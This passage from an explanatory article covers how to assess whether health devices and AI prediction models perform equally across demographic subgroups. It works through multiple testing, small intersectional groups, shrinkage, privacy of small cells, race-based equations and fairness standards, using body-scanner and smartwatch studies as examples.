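The published tables mark both groups of men "N.S." (not significant). The scanner is accurate on average for the men of normal weight, but almost nothing is known about its accuracy for the underweight men. Its bias for the Asian women is probably real but may be too small to matter.

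The result depends on the window, so researchers have to choose it before they see the data. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which concerns AI models in medicine, uses 0.10 as the smallest difference in AUROC that matters clinically. It recommends justifying such numbers in the analysis plan rather than adjusting them to the test results.

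Equivalence tests need many participants. With a standard deviation of 3.56 points and a window of ±1 point, a device with no bias needs about 110 people in a subgroup for an 80% chance of passing. If its true bias is half a point, it needs more than 300. A company that can't recruit that many can still publish the confidence interval for the bias, so readers can see how large a bias the test has ruled out.

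### How many differences would chance produce?

Wong and colleagues divided each sex separately by age (three groups), BMI (four groups) and ethnicity (five groups), which makes 24 subgroups. In each subgroup, they tested the scanner's measurements of fat mass, fat-free mass, body fat percentage and visceral fat (the fat around the organs), for a total of 96 tests. If the scanner had no bias in any subgroup, a significance cut-off of 0.05 would produce an average of 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 false positives. They found 16 significant results.

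These 16 findings are not independent. The researchers calculated fat-free mass by subtracting fat mass from body weight, so an error of +0.64 kg in one is an error of −0.64 kg in the other, with the same p-value. Body fat percentage is fat mass divided by weight, so its error is usually in the same direction as the error in fat mass. A chance error in fat mass therefore produces two false positives, and often three. The average over many such studies would still be 4.8 false positives, but a single study could be far from that average, with none or nine.

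Fat mass alone accounts for 24 of the tests, and on average 1.2 of these would be significant by chance. Five were significant: one for underweight women and four for ethnic groups. If the tests were independent, chance would produce five or more significant results in only about 0.6% of studies. They aren't quite independent, because each person belongs to an age group, a BMI group and an ethnic group. Still, some of the five differences are probably real.

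It is harder to tell which ones. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest safeguard, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 24, or about 0.002. The smallest of the five p-values, for Pacific Islander women, is 0.003, so none passes.

The correction also makes errors in small groups harder to detect. With 24 comparisons, the uncertainty for a group of 16 grows from ±1.7 points to about ±2.7. The more subgroups a company tests, the larger the error in each one must be before the company has to report a difference. The company can avoid this by naming a few main comparisons in advance, publishing the rest as exploratory and repeating any worrying result in new people. A strict correction is not always the cautious choice for a health device, because a missed problem leaves users with wrong readings, while a false alarm leads to another study.

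### How quickly do intersectional groups empty?

Dividing people by several characteristics at once multiplies the number of groups, or cells. Two sexes, the seven race and ethnicity categories in the 2024 US standard and six ten-year age bands make 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 cells. Using three gender categories instead of two sexes makes 126. A sample of 1,000 people spread evenly over 84 cells would have about 12 people in each. But if the sample matched the population, a racial group that makes up 1% of the population would have only about ten people across its 12 cells.

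*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women aged 80 or over, and six were Hispanic women aged 80 or over. Splitting the patients by two sexes, four age bands and four racial or ethnic groups gave 32 subgroups. Eight had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

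Subgroups can be small even when a study recruits across categories. Dividing the body scanner study's 346 women by age, BMI and ethnic group gives 60 cells. The largest cell has 14 women, 48 cells have fewer than ten, and seven are empty.

Researchers don't need to test each combination of sex and race separately if the errors add up. If a device reads 1 point too high for women, 1 point too high for Black people and 2 points too high for Black women, researchers can work out the error for Black women from the two larger groups. The scanner's errors didn't add up this way, since it underestimated fat in Black women but not in Black men. This is an interaction between sex and race, and detecting one takes a lot of data. In a test with four groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a difference between two halves of the sample, so detecting an interaction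 of the same size takes four times as many people.

### Why does the largest gap look too large?

Readers of a subgroup table tend to compare the best and worst results. The gap between them is usually larger than the true gap, because chance raises some groups' results and lowers others'. The next table shows the average gap to expect between the highest and lowest mean bias for a device that is equally accurate for everyone, again assuming a standard deviation of 3.56 points.

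| Number of groups | 16 people in each | 100 people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 24 | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that common summaries of disparity all exaggerate it in this way, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean. In the paper's simulations, dividing the same 5,000 people into more groups increased the exaggeration. A company could therefore wrongly conclude that its device's performance varies more by race than by sex, only because there are more racial groups and some are small.

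They derived an exact formula for one summary, the variance of the groups' results:

average observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Researchers can therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance, and count a negative result as zero. In the scanner study, the mean biases for the five ethnic groups of men have a variance of 0.60, and the average squared standard error, recovered from the p-values, is about 0.19. That leaves 0.41, so the true biases have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.6 kg, compared with 0.8 kg before the correction. This estimate is rough because there are only five groups.

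Bootstrapping, the usual way of putting an interval around such a summary, adds a second layer of chance variation. It repeatedly draws new samples from the original one and recalculates the result. Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests of a model that was equally accurate for 100 groups. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero, and neither did a version that subtracted the standard errors once. A version that also subtracted the variation added by the bootstrap contained zero in more than 99% of the tests.

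The correction can change a study's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's sensitivity differed by race and by age. With the correction, both intervals included zero.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes scoring a gap as zero if its confidence interval contains zero, and otherwise as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The scanner's mean bias for Pacific Islander men was −1.45 kg, with a 95% interval of about −2.8 to −0.1 kg, so their score would be 0.1 kg. The three underweight men would score zero, although their measured bias was twice as large. This score guards against blaming a device for a gap that could be due to chance, but a device could get a perfect score because its maker tested very few people.

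### Getting more data

The most direct remedy is to oversample, which means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would give. This costs money, and the company then has to reweight the overall average, as it does with recruitment quotas.

Taking more readings from the same people is cheap, but it is a weak substitute for recruiting more people. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that many readings per person can't replace independent participants when the aim is to learn about a population. If half the variation in a watch's errors comes from differences between people, 20 readings from each of 16 people provide about as much information on the mean bias as single readings from 30 people, and even unlimited readings from those 16 would provide no more than single readings from 32.

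Treating repeated measurements from the same person as independent can produce false findings. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers to compare how often speech-recognition programs misrecognized the speech of Black and White women and men. When they treated every clip as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's clips first, though the differences by race and by gender remained.

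Recruiting more people also doesn't help if they don't represent the subgroup. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, drew samples from a collection of chatbot responses that users had rated. They deliberately made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be chosen as the others. As the samples grew, the average rating stayed wrong by the same moderate amount, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. A company that recruits all its older Black participants from one running club would have the same problem, because adding more members would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

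A company with millions of users might guess their race instead of asking. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines ways of doing this, including BISG, a widely used method that relies on surnames and addresses. BISG was least reliable for the two smallest groups, which most need more data. Its AUROC was 0.61 and 0.77 for those groups, compared with over 0.9 for all the others.

#### Merging groups and pooling studies

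Herlihy and colleagues observe that testers usually drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Merging works if the groups have similar errors. For example, the scanner underestimated fat by 1.55 kg in 28 Pacific Islander women and by 1.45 kg in 16 Pacific Islander men. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an underestimate of 1.5 kg, with an interval of about 0.8 to 2.3 kg, narrower than either group's own. But merging Black women with Black men would mostly cancel out their errors. Testers have to look at the separate results first, and in small groups those may be too uncertain to show whether merging is safe.

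Researchers can also pool results for the same group from several studies, usually weighting each by 1 ÷ standard error². Four studies with 16 Pacific Islander men each would halve the standard error for the group from 0.64 to 0.32 kg. But the studies may have used different software versions or reference methods, in which case the pooled average might not describe any device on sale. Pooling also requires every study to have published its results by subgroup.

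### Borrowing from other groups

Partial pooling is a compromise between a group's own result and the average for all groups. Statisticians also call it shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results toward the middle. Kawano and colleagues give the standard formula for the weight on the group's own result:

weight = spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the groups' true biases. A group's own result gets nearly all the weight when it is precise and little when it is uncertain. The rest goes to the overall average or to a prediction from the group's characteristics.

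For the 16 Pacific Islander men, the scanner's mean bias was −1.45 kg, with a standard error of 0.64 kg. The average for all men was close to zero, so a combined estimate pulls this group's result toward zero. If the standard deviation of true bias between groups is 0.5 kg, the group's own result gets a weighting of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.41), or 0.38, and the new estimate is 0.38 × −1.45 = −0.55 kg. Its 95% interval runs from about −1.3 to +0.2 kg, which includes zero, although the original bias was statistically significant.

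This result depends heavily on the assumed spread. A spread of 0.2 kg would give an estimate of −0.1 kg, and a spread of 1 kg would give −1.0 kg. The spread of 0.64 kg from the correction by Lum and colleagues would give −0.7 kg.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, because the most extreme results are usually partly due to chance. But if the scanner really underestimates fat by 1.45 kg in Pacific Islander men, the shrunken estimate omits more than 60% of that error. Shrinkage is most likely to obscure a real error when a group is both small and unlike the others, because its own data get little weight and the other groups are a poor guide.

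The simple calculation leaves out a reason to think the error is real. The scanner had nearly the same bias for Pacific Islander women, for whom the researchers had fitted a separate formula. Body shape may not be the cause, since a flaw in one site's DXA correction could also affect both sexes. But the two results suggest borrowing information from Pacific Islander women rather than from White and Asian men.

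#### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues' method can borrow information across cells in this way. It predicts each cell's result from separate terms for race, age and sex, a term for each exact combination, and other facts about the people in the cell, such as how many diagnoses they had. A penalty pushes terms toward zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns each cell's own result, and with a very large one, every cell gets the same result. The researchers choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on data they have set aside.

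The researchers tested the method on a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so that they knew the true result for every subgroup. Then they repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and estimated the results from each. Structured regression and two simpler kinds of shrinkage gave much more accurate estimates than the raw results, especially in subgroups of 25 people or fewer. For structured regression, the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

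Even so, the method could not detect differences between groups in the share of returning patients the model missed. Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to wide intervals and small samples, and warn against reading it as evidence that the model performs equally well across groups.

#### When borrowing fails

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compared a method that shrinks estimates heavily with one that borrows more cautiously, using simulated educational test results. When the groups were alike, heavy shrinkage was far more accurate, with an average error of 6.8 points in cells of up to three people, compared with 19.3 for the cautious method. When the groups truly differed, heavy shrinkage still did better in the smallest cells. But in cells of 11 to 30 people its average error was larger, 8.7 points compared with 7.8, though the two methods were about equal on a measure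 that gives more weight to large errors. Those cells had enough data to show that they were different, and heavy shrinkage partly overrode that evidence.

The formula also assumes that each group's measured result follows a bell curve around its true value, and that the groups' true values follow a common pattern. Kawano and colleagues note that both assumptions matter most in small groups, whose estimates rely most on data from the other groups, and that the bell-curve assumption is least reliable there.

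*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* uses shrinkage only as a secondary analysis. A device maker could do the same by publishing each group's own result and interval, the shrunken estimate, and the assumed spread. Readers who think a group is unlike the others could then use that group's own result.

### Finding groups that nobody named

All these methods start from groups that someone chose to record. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for groups by computer, using 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart.

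First, CLIP, a general-purpose image model, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. A clustering program then sorted 22,263 images into 15 groups, so that images in a group looked similar and got similar predictions from the heart model. The researchers assigned 22,281 other images to the same groups and measured the heart model's accuracy in each. Using new images guards against groups that exist only by chance in one sample. The researchers also calculated Wilson confidence intervals and applied the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons.

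| | Groups the computer found | Groups from recorded information |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| Groups whose accuracy differed significantly from everyone else's | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |

To see what the members of each group found by the computer had in common, Bissoto and colleagues compared recorded information such as sex, age, race, BMI, the angle of the X-ray and other findings in the chest. One group consisted largely of men with a high BMI, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. The model's separate results for men and for people with a high BMI were not as poor.

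To check that the method finds real groups, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in images with an enlarged heart. The method was given no information about the marks, but it separated the images into groups with neither mark, either one, or both.

The large gaps in the table result partly from how the method works. It groups images by the model's predictions, so it can put together images for which the model nearly always predicts an enlarged heart. Such a group will have high sensitivity and low specificity. The least accurate group was like this, with 98% sensitivity and 2% specificity, and the researchers found no other characteristic that explained it. Several other groups also remained wholly or partly unexplained.

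A developer may still be able to improve a model for a group without fully understanding the group. One group with low accuracy contained many people with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

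A watch maker could try the same approach on recordings of the pulse signal. A smart scale records only weight and a few electrical values, so a clustering program would have much less information to use. The method also needs far more data than most device studies collect. The smallest group that Bissoto and colleagues found had 223 images, while the median study in Schipper and colleagues' review of wearables had 30 participants in total.

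### Privacy in small groups

Publishing results for very small groups can reveal personal information about their members. The body scanner study includes a table of average age, height, weight and body fat for each combination of sex, age group and BMI group. Two of the combinations each contain only one man, so the averages are his own measurements, and the table also lists his ethnicity. Someone who knew that an acquaintance had taken part might recognize him and learn his body fat percentage.

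Leaving out the smallest groups doesn't always prevent readers from working out one person's result. Suppose a company reports an average body fat of 24% for 16 men and, in another table, 23% for the 15 of them who are under 60. The total for all 16 is 16 × 24 = 384, and the total for the 15 is 15 × 23 = 345. The remaining man therefore has 384 − 345 = 39% body fat.

The risk is greater when membership of the group is private. If a table shows one participant whose gender differs from their sex assigned at birth, a reader who can identify that person from their age and height learns that they are transgender.

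Publishers often withhold any cell below a minimum size, but a strict minimum removes the groups whose results are hardest to find elsewhere. A company can instead reduce the risk of identifying people by using wider age bands, publishing a small group's mean bias and interval without its members' heights and weights, or giving detailed data only to approved researchers, as Wong and colleagues do. For a group of one or two, even the mean bias may reveal too much. The company can then state how many members it tested and that it has no usable accuracy figure for them.

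## What does a difference between groups show, and is equal accuracy fair?

A difference in accuracy shows that a device works less well for one group on average, but not why, or whether a better device would close the gap. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible prediction model usually performs unequally across groups that differ in age, health or other characteristics. Equal accuracy is therefore an unreliable test of fairness, although only some gaps are excusable for this reason.

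### How a perfect model can be unequal

Suppose an app sorts its users into three categories by their readings and sends an alert when the risk of high blood pressure is above 50%. The risks in the table are exactly right for members of both groups.

| Readings | Have high blood pressure | App's answer | Answers that are correct | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | No alert | 90% | 80% | 20% |
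| Medium | 40% | No alert | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| High | 90% | Alert | 90% | 10% | 20% |

The app is right for 87% of group A and 72% of group B. No other rule based on these readings could do better for either group, because the app already gives the more likely answer in every category. The app is less accurate for group B because most of its members have medium readings, which are the least informative.

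To close this gap, the company would need a new measurement that separates the people with medium readings who have high blood pressure from those who don't. Training the app on more people wouldn't close it.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues describe four simple patterns. They assume that unmeasured causes, such as diet or living conditions, are distributed differently across groups, rather than treating a person's group as a direct cause of anything.

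| Pattern | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, although people with the same inputs have the same risk | An app predicts high blood pressure from age and weight, and one group is older |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same inputs | Both groups have the same ages and weights, but one eats more salt, which the app doesn't ask about |
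| Label shift | How common the condition is, although it produces the same readings in both groups | Atrial fibrillation is more common in one group but disturbs everyone's pulse in the same way |
| Presentation shift | The readings that the condition produces | Two people have the same blood oxygen, but an oximeter receives different light signals from dark and light skin |

Real groups often differ in more than one of these ways.

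The pattern determines which measures of accuracy stay equal. Under covariate shift, the best possible model's risk estimates are equally reliable in both groups, so in each group, 40% of the people with an estimate of 40% have the condition. The model's sensitivity can still differ. Under label shift, a model that doesn't use group membership has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but its alerts are correct more often in the group where the condition is more common, as in the earlier calculation for Apple's hypertension alert. Under outcome or presentation shift, such a model may differ between the groups on all these measures.

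If the best possible model also uses group membership, its risk estimates become equally reliable under all four patterns. But this can make sensitivity unequal where it was equal before. When a condition is more common in one group, the model alerts members of that group on less evidence, so it catches more of their cases and gives them more false alarms. A company therefore generally can't provide both equally reliable risk estimates and equal error rates.

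#### Weak signals and missing data

Sensors often produce presentation shift because bodies differ physically, and Yfantidou and colleagues collected many examples. Sound-based breathing monitors receive less information from women because women's chests reflect less of the signal. Wrist sensors for blood pressure get a poorer signal from overweight people. In one speech system, dreadlocks blocked a gap the device needed to pick up sound.

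A gap can also arise because the developers had too little data from one group. The two causes often occur together. In one breathing study, women's signals were weaker and women were also under-represented in the training data. Recruiting more women would help the software but wouldn't strengthen the signal. Developers can find out how much the shortage of data matters by retraining the model on a balanced sample. When one team did this for a speech-recognition system, whether a voice was male or female made less difference.

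Dividing a gap exactly between several causes is harder. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates how a model's performance would change if hospitals differed in only one respect, such as how experts mark the images. But each cause's share depends on the order in which the researchers change the causes. Suppose a watch's error rises by 1 beat per minute with dark skin, by 1 with a loose strap and by 4 with both. Skin accounts for 1 beat if the researchers change it first and 3 if they change it after the strap.

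### Comparing people who are alike

Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation" to check whether a particular characteristic explains a gap. The tester reweights everyone in the test so that the whole sample has the same mix of that characteristic as one group, then compares the algorithm's performance on the reweighted sample with its performance on the group. Each person's weight is proportional to the chance that someone with their value of the characteristic belongs to the group.

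Suppose 100 people from each group test the app. Of these 200 people, 100 have low readings, 70 medium and 30 high, and the app is right for 79.5% of them, 7.5 points more than for group B alone. To match group B's mix of readings, the tester gives people with low readings a weight of 20 ÷ 100, those with medium readings 60 ÷ 70, and those with high readings 20 ÷ 30. The weighted sample has 20% low, 60% medium and 20% high readings, and the app is right for 72% of it, the same as for group B. The difference in readings therefore accounts for the whole gap. If the app's accuracy for group B had been 68%, the remaining 4 points would have needed another explanation.

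The method can also be used to excuse a bad model. Suppose the app makes the mistake of alerting everyone with medium readings. It is right for only 40% of those people, and its accuracy falls to 85% in group A and 60% in group B. The weighted sample also scores 60%, so the readings again seem to explain the whole gap, even though a better rule would have been right for 72% of group B. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the comparison can't distinguish errors that a better model would avoid from errors that no model could avoid with the same inputs. A company that had recruited too few people with medium readings could use the comparison to claim that its model's errors were unavoidable.

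#### Simulations and census records

Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew how the groups differed. In each of seven settings, they generated 70,000 records, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the other 20,000. For models that didn't use group membership, matching on the inputs removed the gap only under covariate shift or when the groups' inputs barely overlapped. Adding group membership to the inputs improved predictions in every setting except those two. Matching on the true condition removed the gap only under label shift, and only for models that didn't use group membership.

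They also used California census survey records from 2013 to 2018, whose true pattern nobody knows. One task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000 a year. Inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained much of the difference in performance between racial groups, and adding race improved the predictions only slightly. The other task was to predict whether someone with a low income had public health insurance. For this task, the inputs generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race helped for nearly every group. People of different races with the same recorded characteristics therefore had different chances of having public insurance, for reasons missing from the data.

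The income task also shows how a shared model can fit one group poorly. An "Other" group combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who made up 8,910 of about 950,000 people. Even when the model included race as an input, its risk estimates were less reliable for this group. Using a separate model for each group corrected this. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the group was too small to influence the shared model enough.

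### How much of a body fat gap remains after matching?

The same method can show whether differences in body size explain the body scanner's errors. Wong and colleagues published the scanner's average error for women in each BMI category, from +1.23 kg of fat (an overestimate) for underweight women to −0.54 kg (an underestimate) for women with obesity. They also published how many women of each ethnic group were in each category. Combining these figures gives the average error to expect for women in each ethnic group if the error depended only on BMI.

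| Women | Average error (kg) | Error expected from the group's BMI (kg) | Remaining error (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +0.64 | 0.00 | +0.64 |
| Black | −0.81 | −0.20 | −0.61 |
| Hispanic | +0.36 | −0.16 | +0.52 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | −1.55 | −0.27 | −1.28 |
| White | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.06 |

BMI explains less than a fifth of the gap between Black and White women, and the error for Hispanic women grows after matching. However, four broad BMI categories are a crude measure of body fat. Lee, Bountziouka and colleagues also found in *Ethnic Variability in Body Size, Proportions and Composition in Children* (2014) that a given BMI is more likely to mean a high amount of fat in South Asian children than in White children. A better test would match individual women by body fat on the DXA scan.

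Ethnicity doesn't explain the error for underweight women either. Their ethnic mix would account for an overestimate of only about 0.2 kg, but Wong and colleagues measured 1.23 kg. When they added ethnicity to the formula, it still overestimated these women's fat (P = 0.029). The researchers suspect that the study had too few underweight women to fit the formula to their range of body shapes.

#### Women and men

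A gap between two groups can reverse when matched members of each are compared. In Carrier and colleagues' study, the smartwatch overstated body fat more for men than for women on average. But the lines they fitted to their data predict a slightly larger overestimate for a woman than for a man if both have 20% body fat. At 30%, the lines predict that the watch will overstate the woman's body fat by about 0.5 percentage points and understate the man's by 1.5.

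This doesn't prove that the watch treats women worse. When a formula uses a person's sex, uncertain estimates tend to fall closer to the average for that sex than the true values do. A woman with 20% body fat is lean for a woman, so her estimate is likely to be too high. A man with 30% has more fat than most men, so his is likely to be too low. Pfohl and colleagues similarly don't expect a model that uses group membership to perform equally well across groups, even when the people compared have the same true outcome.

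### When volunteers differ from users

A test on volunteers may show a gap between groups that doesn't exist among customers, or miss one that does. Suppose that most volunteers from group B have low readings, in the same proportion as in group A. The app would then be right for 87% of both groups in the test, but still for only 72% of group B among its actual users.

In this example, each person's risk estimate is still correct, and only the averages are misleading. The company can correct the averages by reweighting the results if it knows its customers' readings and has tested enough people with medium readings.

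The problem is worse when taking part depends on the condition itself. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, 80% of healthy people in both groups enter the data, but only 50% of people with the condition in the first group and 25% in the second do. If the true risk at some reading is 20% in both groups, a model trained on these participants will underestimate it, at 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. Testing the model on more people recruited in the same way wouldn't reveal these errors, because the estimates would match the new data.

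Such differences in recruitment are common. In *Are Ethnic and Gender Specific Equations Needed to Derive Fat Free Mass* (Nightingale, Rudnicka and colleagues, 2013), a study of London schoolchildren, 72% of invited White children took part, as did 64% of South Asian children and 57% of Black African or Caribbean children. Nightingale and colleagues argue that body composition varied widely enough within each group to produce accurate equations. That argument is good if children's willingness to take part depended only on characteristics in the equation, such as weight, but weaker if children with more fat were more likely to refuse than others of the same height and weight.

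Studies of many devices include too few participants from some groups to look for a gap. Yfantidou and colleagues found that, among the wearable-computing papers that reported race, the average study had 625 participants, 556 of them White. One study of atrial fibrillation couldn't assess the effect of skin tone because 88.7% of its participants were White.

### Does adding race or sex to the equation help?

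The scanner's differences between ethnic groups disappeared (P > 0.99) once Wong and colleagues added ethnicity to its formula. Adding group terms to a regression nearly guarantees this result, because a regression is fitted to minimize the total of the squared errors. If each group has its own constant and the formula overestimates one group by an average of 3, lowering that group's constant by 3 reduces the total. The total therefore reaches its minimum only when every group's average error is zero.

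This does much less for individuals. On the invented smart scale, subtracting 3 points from every woman's reading would leave errors of +1, −1, +2 and −2. These average zero, but each reading would still be wrong. A company could use the same method to remove differences in average error between people born in different months.

In the scanner study, the typical error for women was 2.88 kg. Removing each of the five ethnic groups' average error would lower it only to about 2.80 kg. For Pacific Islander women, the typical error would fall more, from about 2.9 to 2.5 kg.

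#### Two studies of London children

Testing the equation on new people provides better evidence. Nightingale and colleagues measured the electrical resistance of 864 children aged 8 to 10 and used heavy water as the reference method. A single equation for everyone overestimated fat-free mass by about 0.6 kg in South Asian children and underestimated it by about 0.7 kg in Black children. They then added terms for ethnicity and gender and applied both the original and the new equation to 4,425 children from another study that included skinfold measurements.

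| Body fat adjusted for height, compared with White children | Skinfolds | Same equation for everyone | Equation with ethnicity and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian children | +6% | +4% | +7% |
| Black children | −10% | 0% | −8% |

Skinfold measurements are a rough reference, but estimates from the equation with ethnicity and gender were closer to them for both groups. This matters to a public health department that wants to identify the children with the most fat. The benefit to any one child was smaller. In the original sample, the added terms raised the share of variation the equation explained from 92.1% to 93.5%, and its errors for about 95% of the children were still between −2.3 and +2.3 kg.

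A year later, Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with 698 London children aged 5 to 11. Their equation explained 94% of the variation with or without ethnicity, and its typical error stayed at 1.61 kg. They also checked the average error in each ethnic group, and none differed significantly from zero. This check was needed because the overall figures can hide a bias in one group, which makes them weak evidence on their own.

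They suggest that age explains the disagreement. Differences in limb size between ethnic groups grow from about the age of nine, and limbs strongly affect the measurement because a leg can have more than eight times the resistance of the trunk. The Black children in their study had longer legs for their height. About half of the children in the calibration test had their sitting height and limb girths measured, but none of the equations Lee and colleagues compared uses these measurements.

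Evidence in adults is also divided. Albert and Delano cite studies from 1977 and 1984 that support corrections for ethnicity, and a 1997 study of African-American women that found body fat percentage more important than race. The 2008 review *Is bioelectrical impedance accurate for use in large epidemiological studies?* reports that most studies found a general equation inaccurate across ethnic groups. The 2022 review *Criterion-Related Validity of Field-Based Methods and Equations for Body Composition Estimation* found only limited evidence that bioimpedance is valid in White adults, and the studies of other groups differed too much for their evidence to be graded.

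### Race or the causes behind it?

The main argument for including race is that it can reduce a known error before anyone has identified the cause. Nightingale and colleagues warn that leaving race out would lead health authorities to underestimate obesity in South Asian children and overestimate it in Black children. Omitting race also doesn't make an equation neutral if its developers fitted it mainly to data from White people. Albert, who is White, suspects that many users would rather give their race or ethnicity than get a less accurate reading.

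The main argument against including race is that everyone in a broad category gets the same correction. A Black woman with short legs would get the correction for a group with long legs on average, and a person with one South Asian and one White parent has no obviously correct option. Race may also stand in for poverty or pollution, as Albert and Delano point out. An equation could then treat the effects of bad living conditions as a fixed trait of a race.

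A matching ethnic label also doesn't guarantee that an equation will work. Lee and colleagues applied an equation from New Zealand to their White participants. For a thin 10-year-old, it underestimated fat-free mass by about 0.75 kg, which would overstate the child's fat by around 15%. This error within one ethnic group is as large as the bias that Nightingale and colleagues found between groups.

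Doctors who measure kidney function have had the same debate. A widely used US formula raised the estimate for Black patients by 16%. In 2021 a national task force recommended a formula without race, along with wider use of a second blood test that depends less on muscle mass. The second test replaces race with a better measurement.

For a smart scale, the equivalent might be leg length, limb girth or hormone status. Pfohl and colleagues' analysis suggests that a developer can check whether such measurements are enough by adding them to the equation and testing whether race or sex still improves its predictions for new people. If neither does, and the test included enough people from each group, the equation no longer needs race or sex.

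The children's studies suggest that such a replacement is possible for sex. In Nightingale and colleagues' sample, girls had about 0.5 kg less fat-free mass than boys with the same height, weight and resistance. In Kyle's equation for adults, the difference is 4.2 kg, about eight times as large, although adults weigh only two or three times as much as the children. Much of what sex stands for in an adult equation therefore probably develops during or after puberty, and hormones are an obvious candidate.

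### Is equal accuracy fair?

Equal accuracy has practical advantages as a standard. Anyone with the results can check it, and a company can't explain away a gap by choosing a convenient characteristic to match on. It also reflects a reasonable expectation that people who pay the same price should get a product that works equally well.

But a company can meet the standard by making the product worse. The blood pressure app would be equally accurate for both groups if it deliberately gave wrong answers to another 15% of group A, which would help nobody in group B. Yfantidou and colleagues note that, for this reason, critics object to some methods of correcting a finished model. Another standard is to make results as good as possible for the worst-served group. For the app, that would mean finding a measurement that helps people with medium readings.

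The argument that a perfect model can perform unequally across groups also doesn't excuse every kind of error. Pfohl and colleagues consider only yes-or-no outcomes, but similar reasoning applies to a body fat reading. Even the best possible equation may have larger individual errors in a group whose bodies vary more. But if it can use group membership, or whatever causes the groups to differ, it should not read 3 points too high on average for one group. A company can correct such a bias once it has measured it reliably, so a large mean bias is harder to excuse than a difference in the spread of errors.

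*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proposes that experts decide which causes of a difference a model may use. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best in a world without the unfair causes. For a body scanner, the experts would probably accept differences in leg length but not a flaw in one site's DXA machine. They might disagree about poverty, which can change a person's body but may itself result from discrimination. Statistics can show how much of a gap poverty explains, but not whether that part of the gap is acceptable.

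Fairness also depends on what people do with the result. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate predictions benefit every group, but point out that even an accurate model can widen inequalities. A blood pressure alert might be equally accurate for rich and poor users, yet help only those who can afford to see a doctor.

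## How accurate is a device for one person?

A device that is almost exactly right on average can still misstate one person's body fat by 5 percentage points or more. Withings advises users to follow the trend instead of the number, because a constant error cancels out when someone compares two readings. But in two tests of about three months, some devices measured people's changes no better than a guess of "no change".

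### What one reading can mean

The smartwatch that Carrier and colleagues tested was within one percentage point of DXA on average. Its limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of individual differences, ran from −7.85 to +6.10 points (DXA minus watch). If the watch shows 25%, a DXA scan could plausibly show anything from 17% to 31%. For a man, 17% is well inside Google's healthy range and 31% is far above it.

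The InBody 770 had a much larger average error, reading 4.6 points too low, but its limits of agreement were narrower (−0.47 to +9.63). Adding 4.6 points to every InBody reading would leave about 95% of people within 5 points of DXA, while the same kind of correction to the watch would leave them within 7. To reduce the remaining scatter, a company has to find out how people whose readings are too high differ from those whose readings are too low.

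#### Errors that depend on body fat

Part of the scatter follows a pattern called proportional bias, in which the error changes with the quantity that the device measures. Carrier and colleagues fitted this line to their data:

watch reading = 0.83 × DXA + 5.11

For someone with 10% body fat by DXA, the line predicts a reading of 13.4%, which is 3.4 points too high. At 30% the predicted reading almost exactly matches DXA, and at 50% it is 46.6%, which is 3.4 points too low. Carrier and colleagues warn mainly about people with more body fat, but the predicted error is just as large for very lean people.

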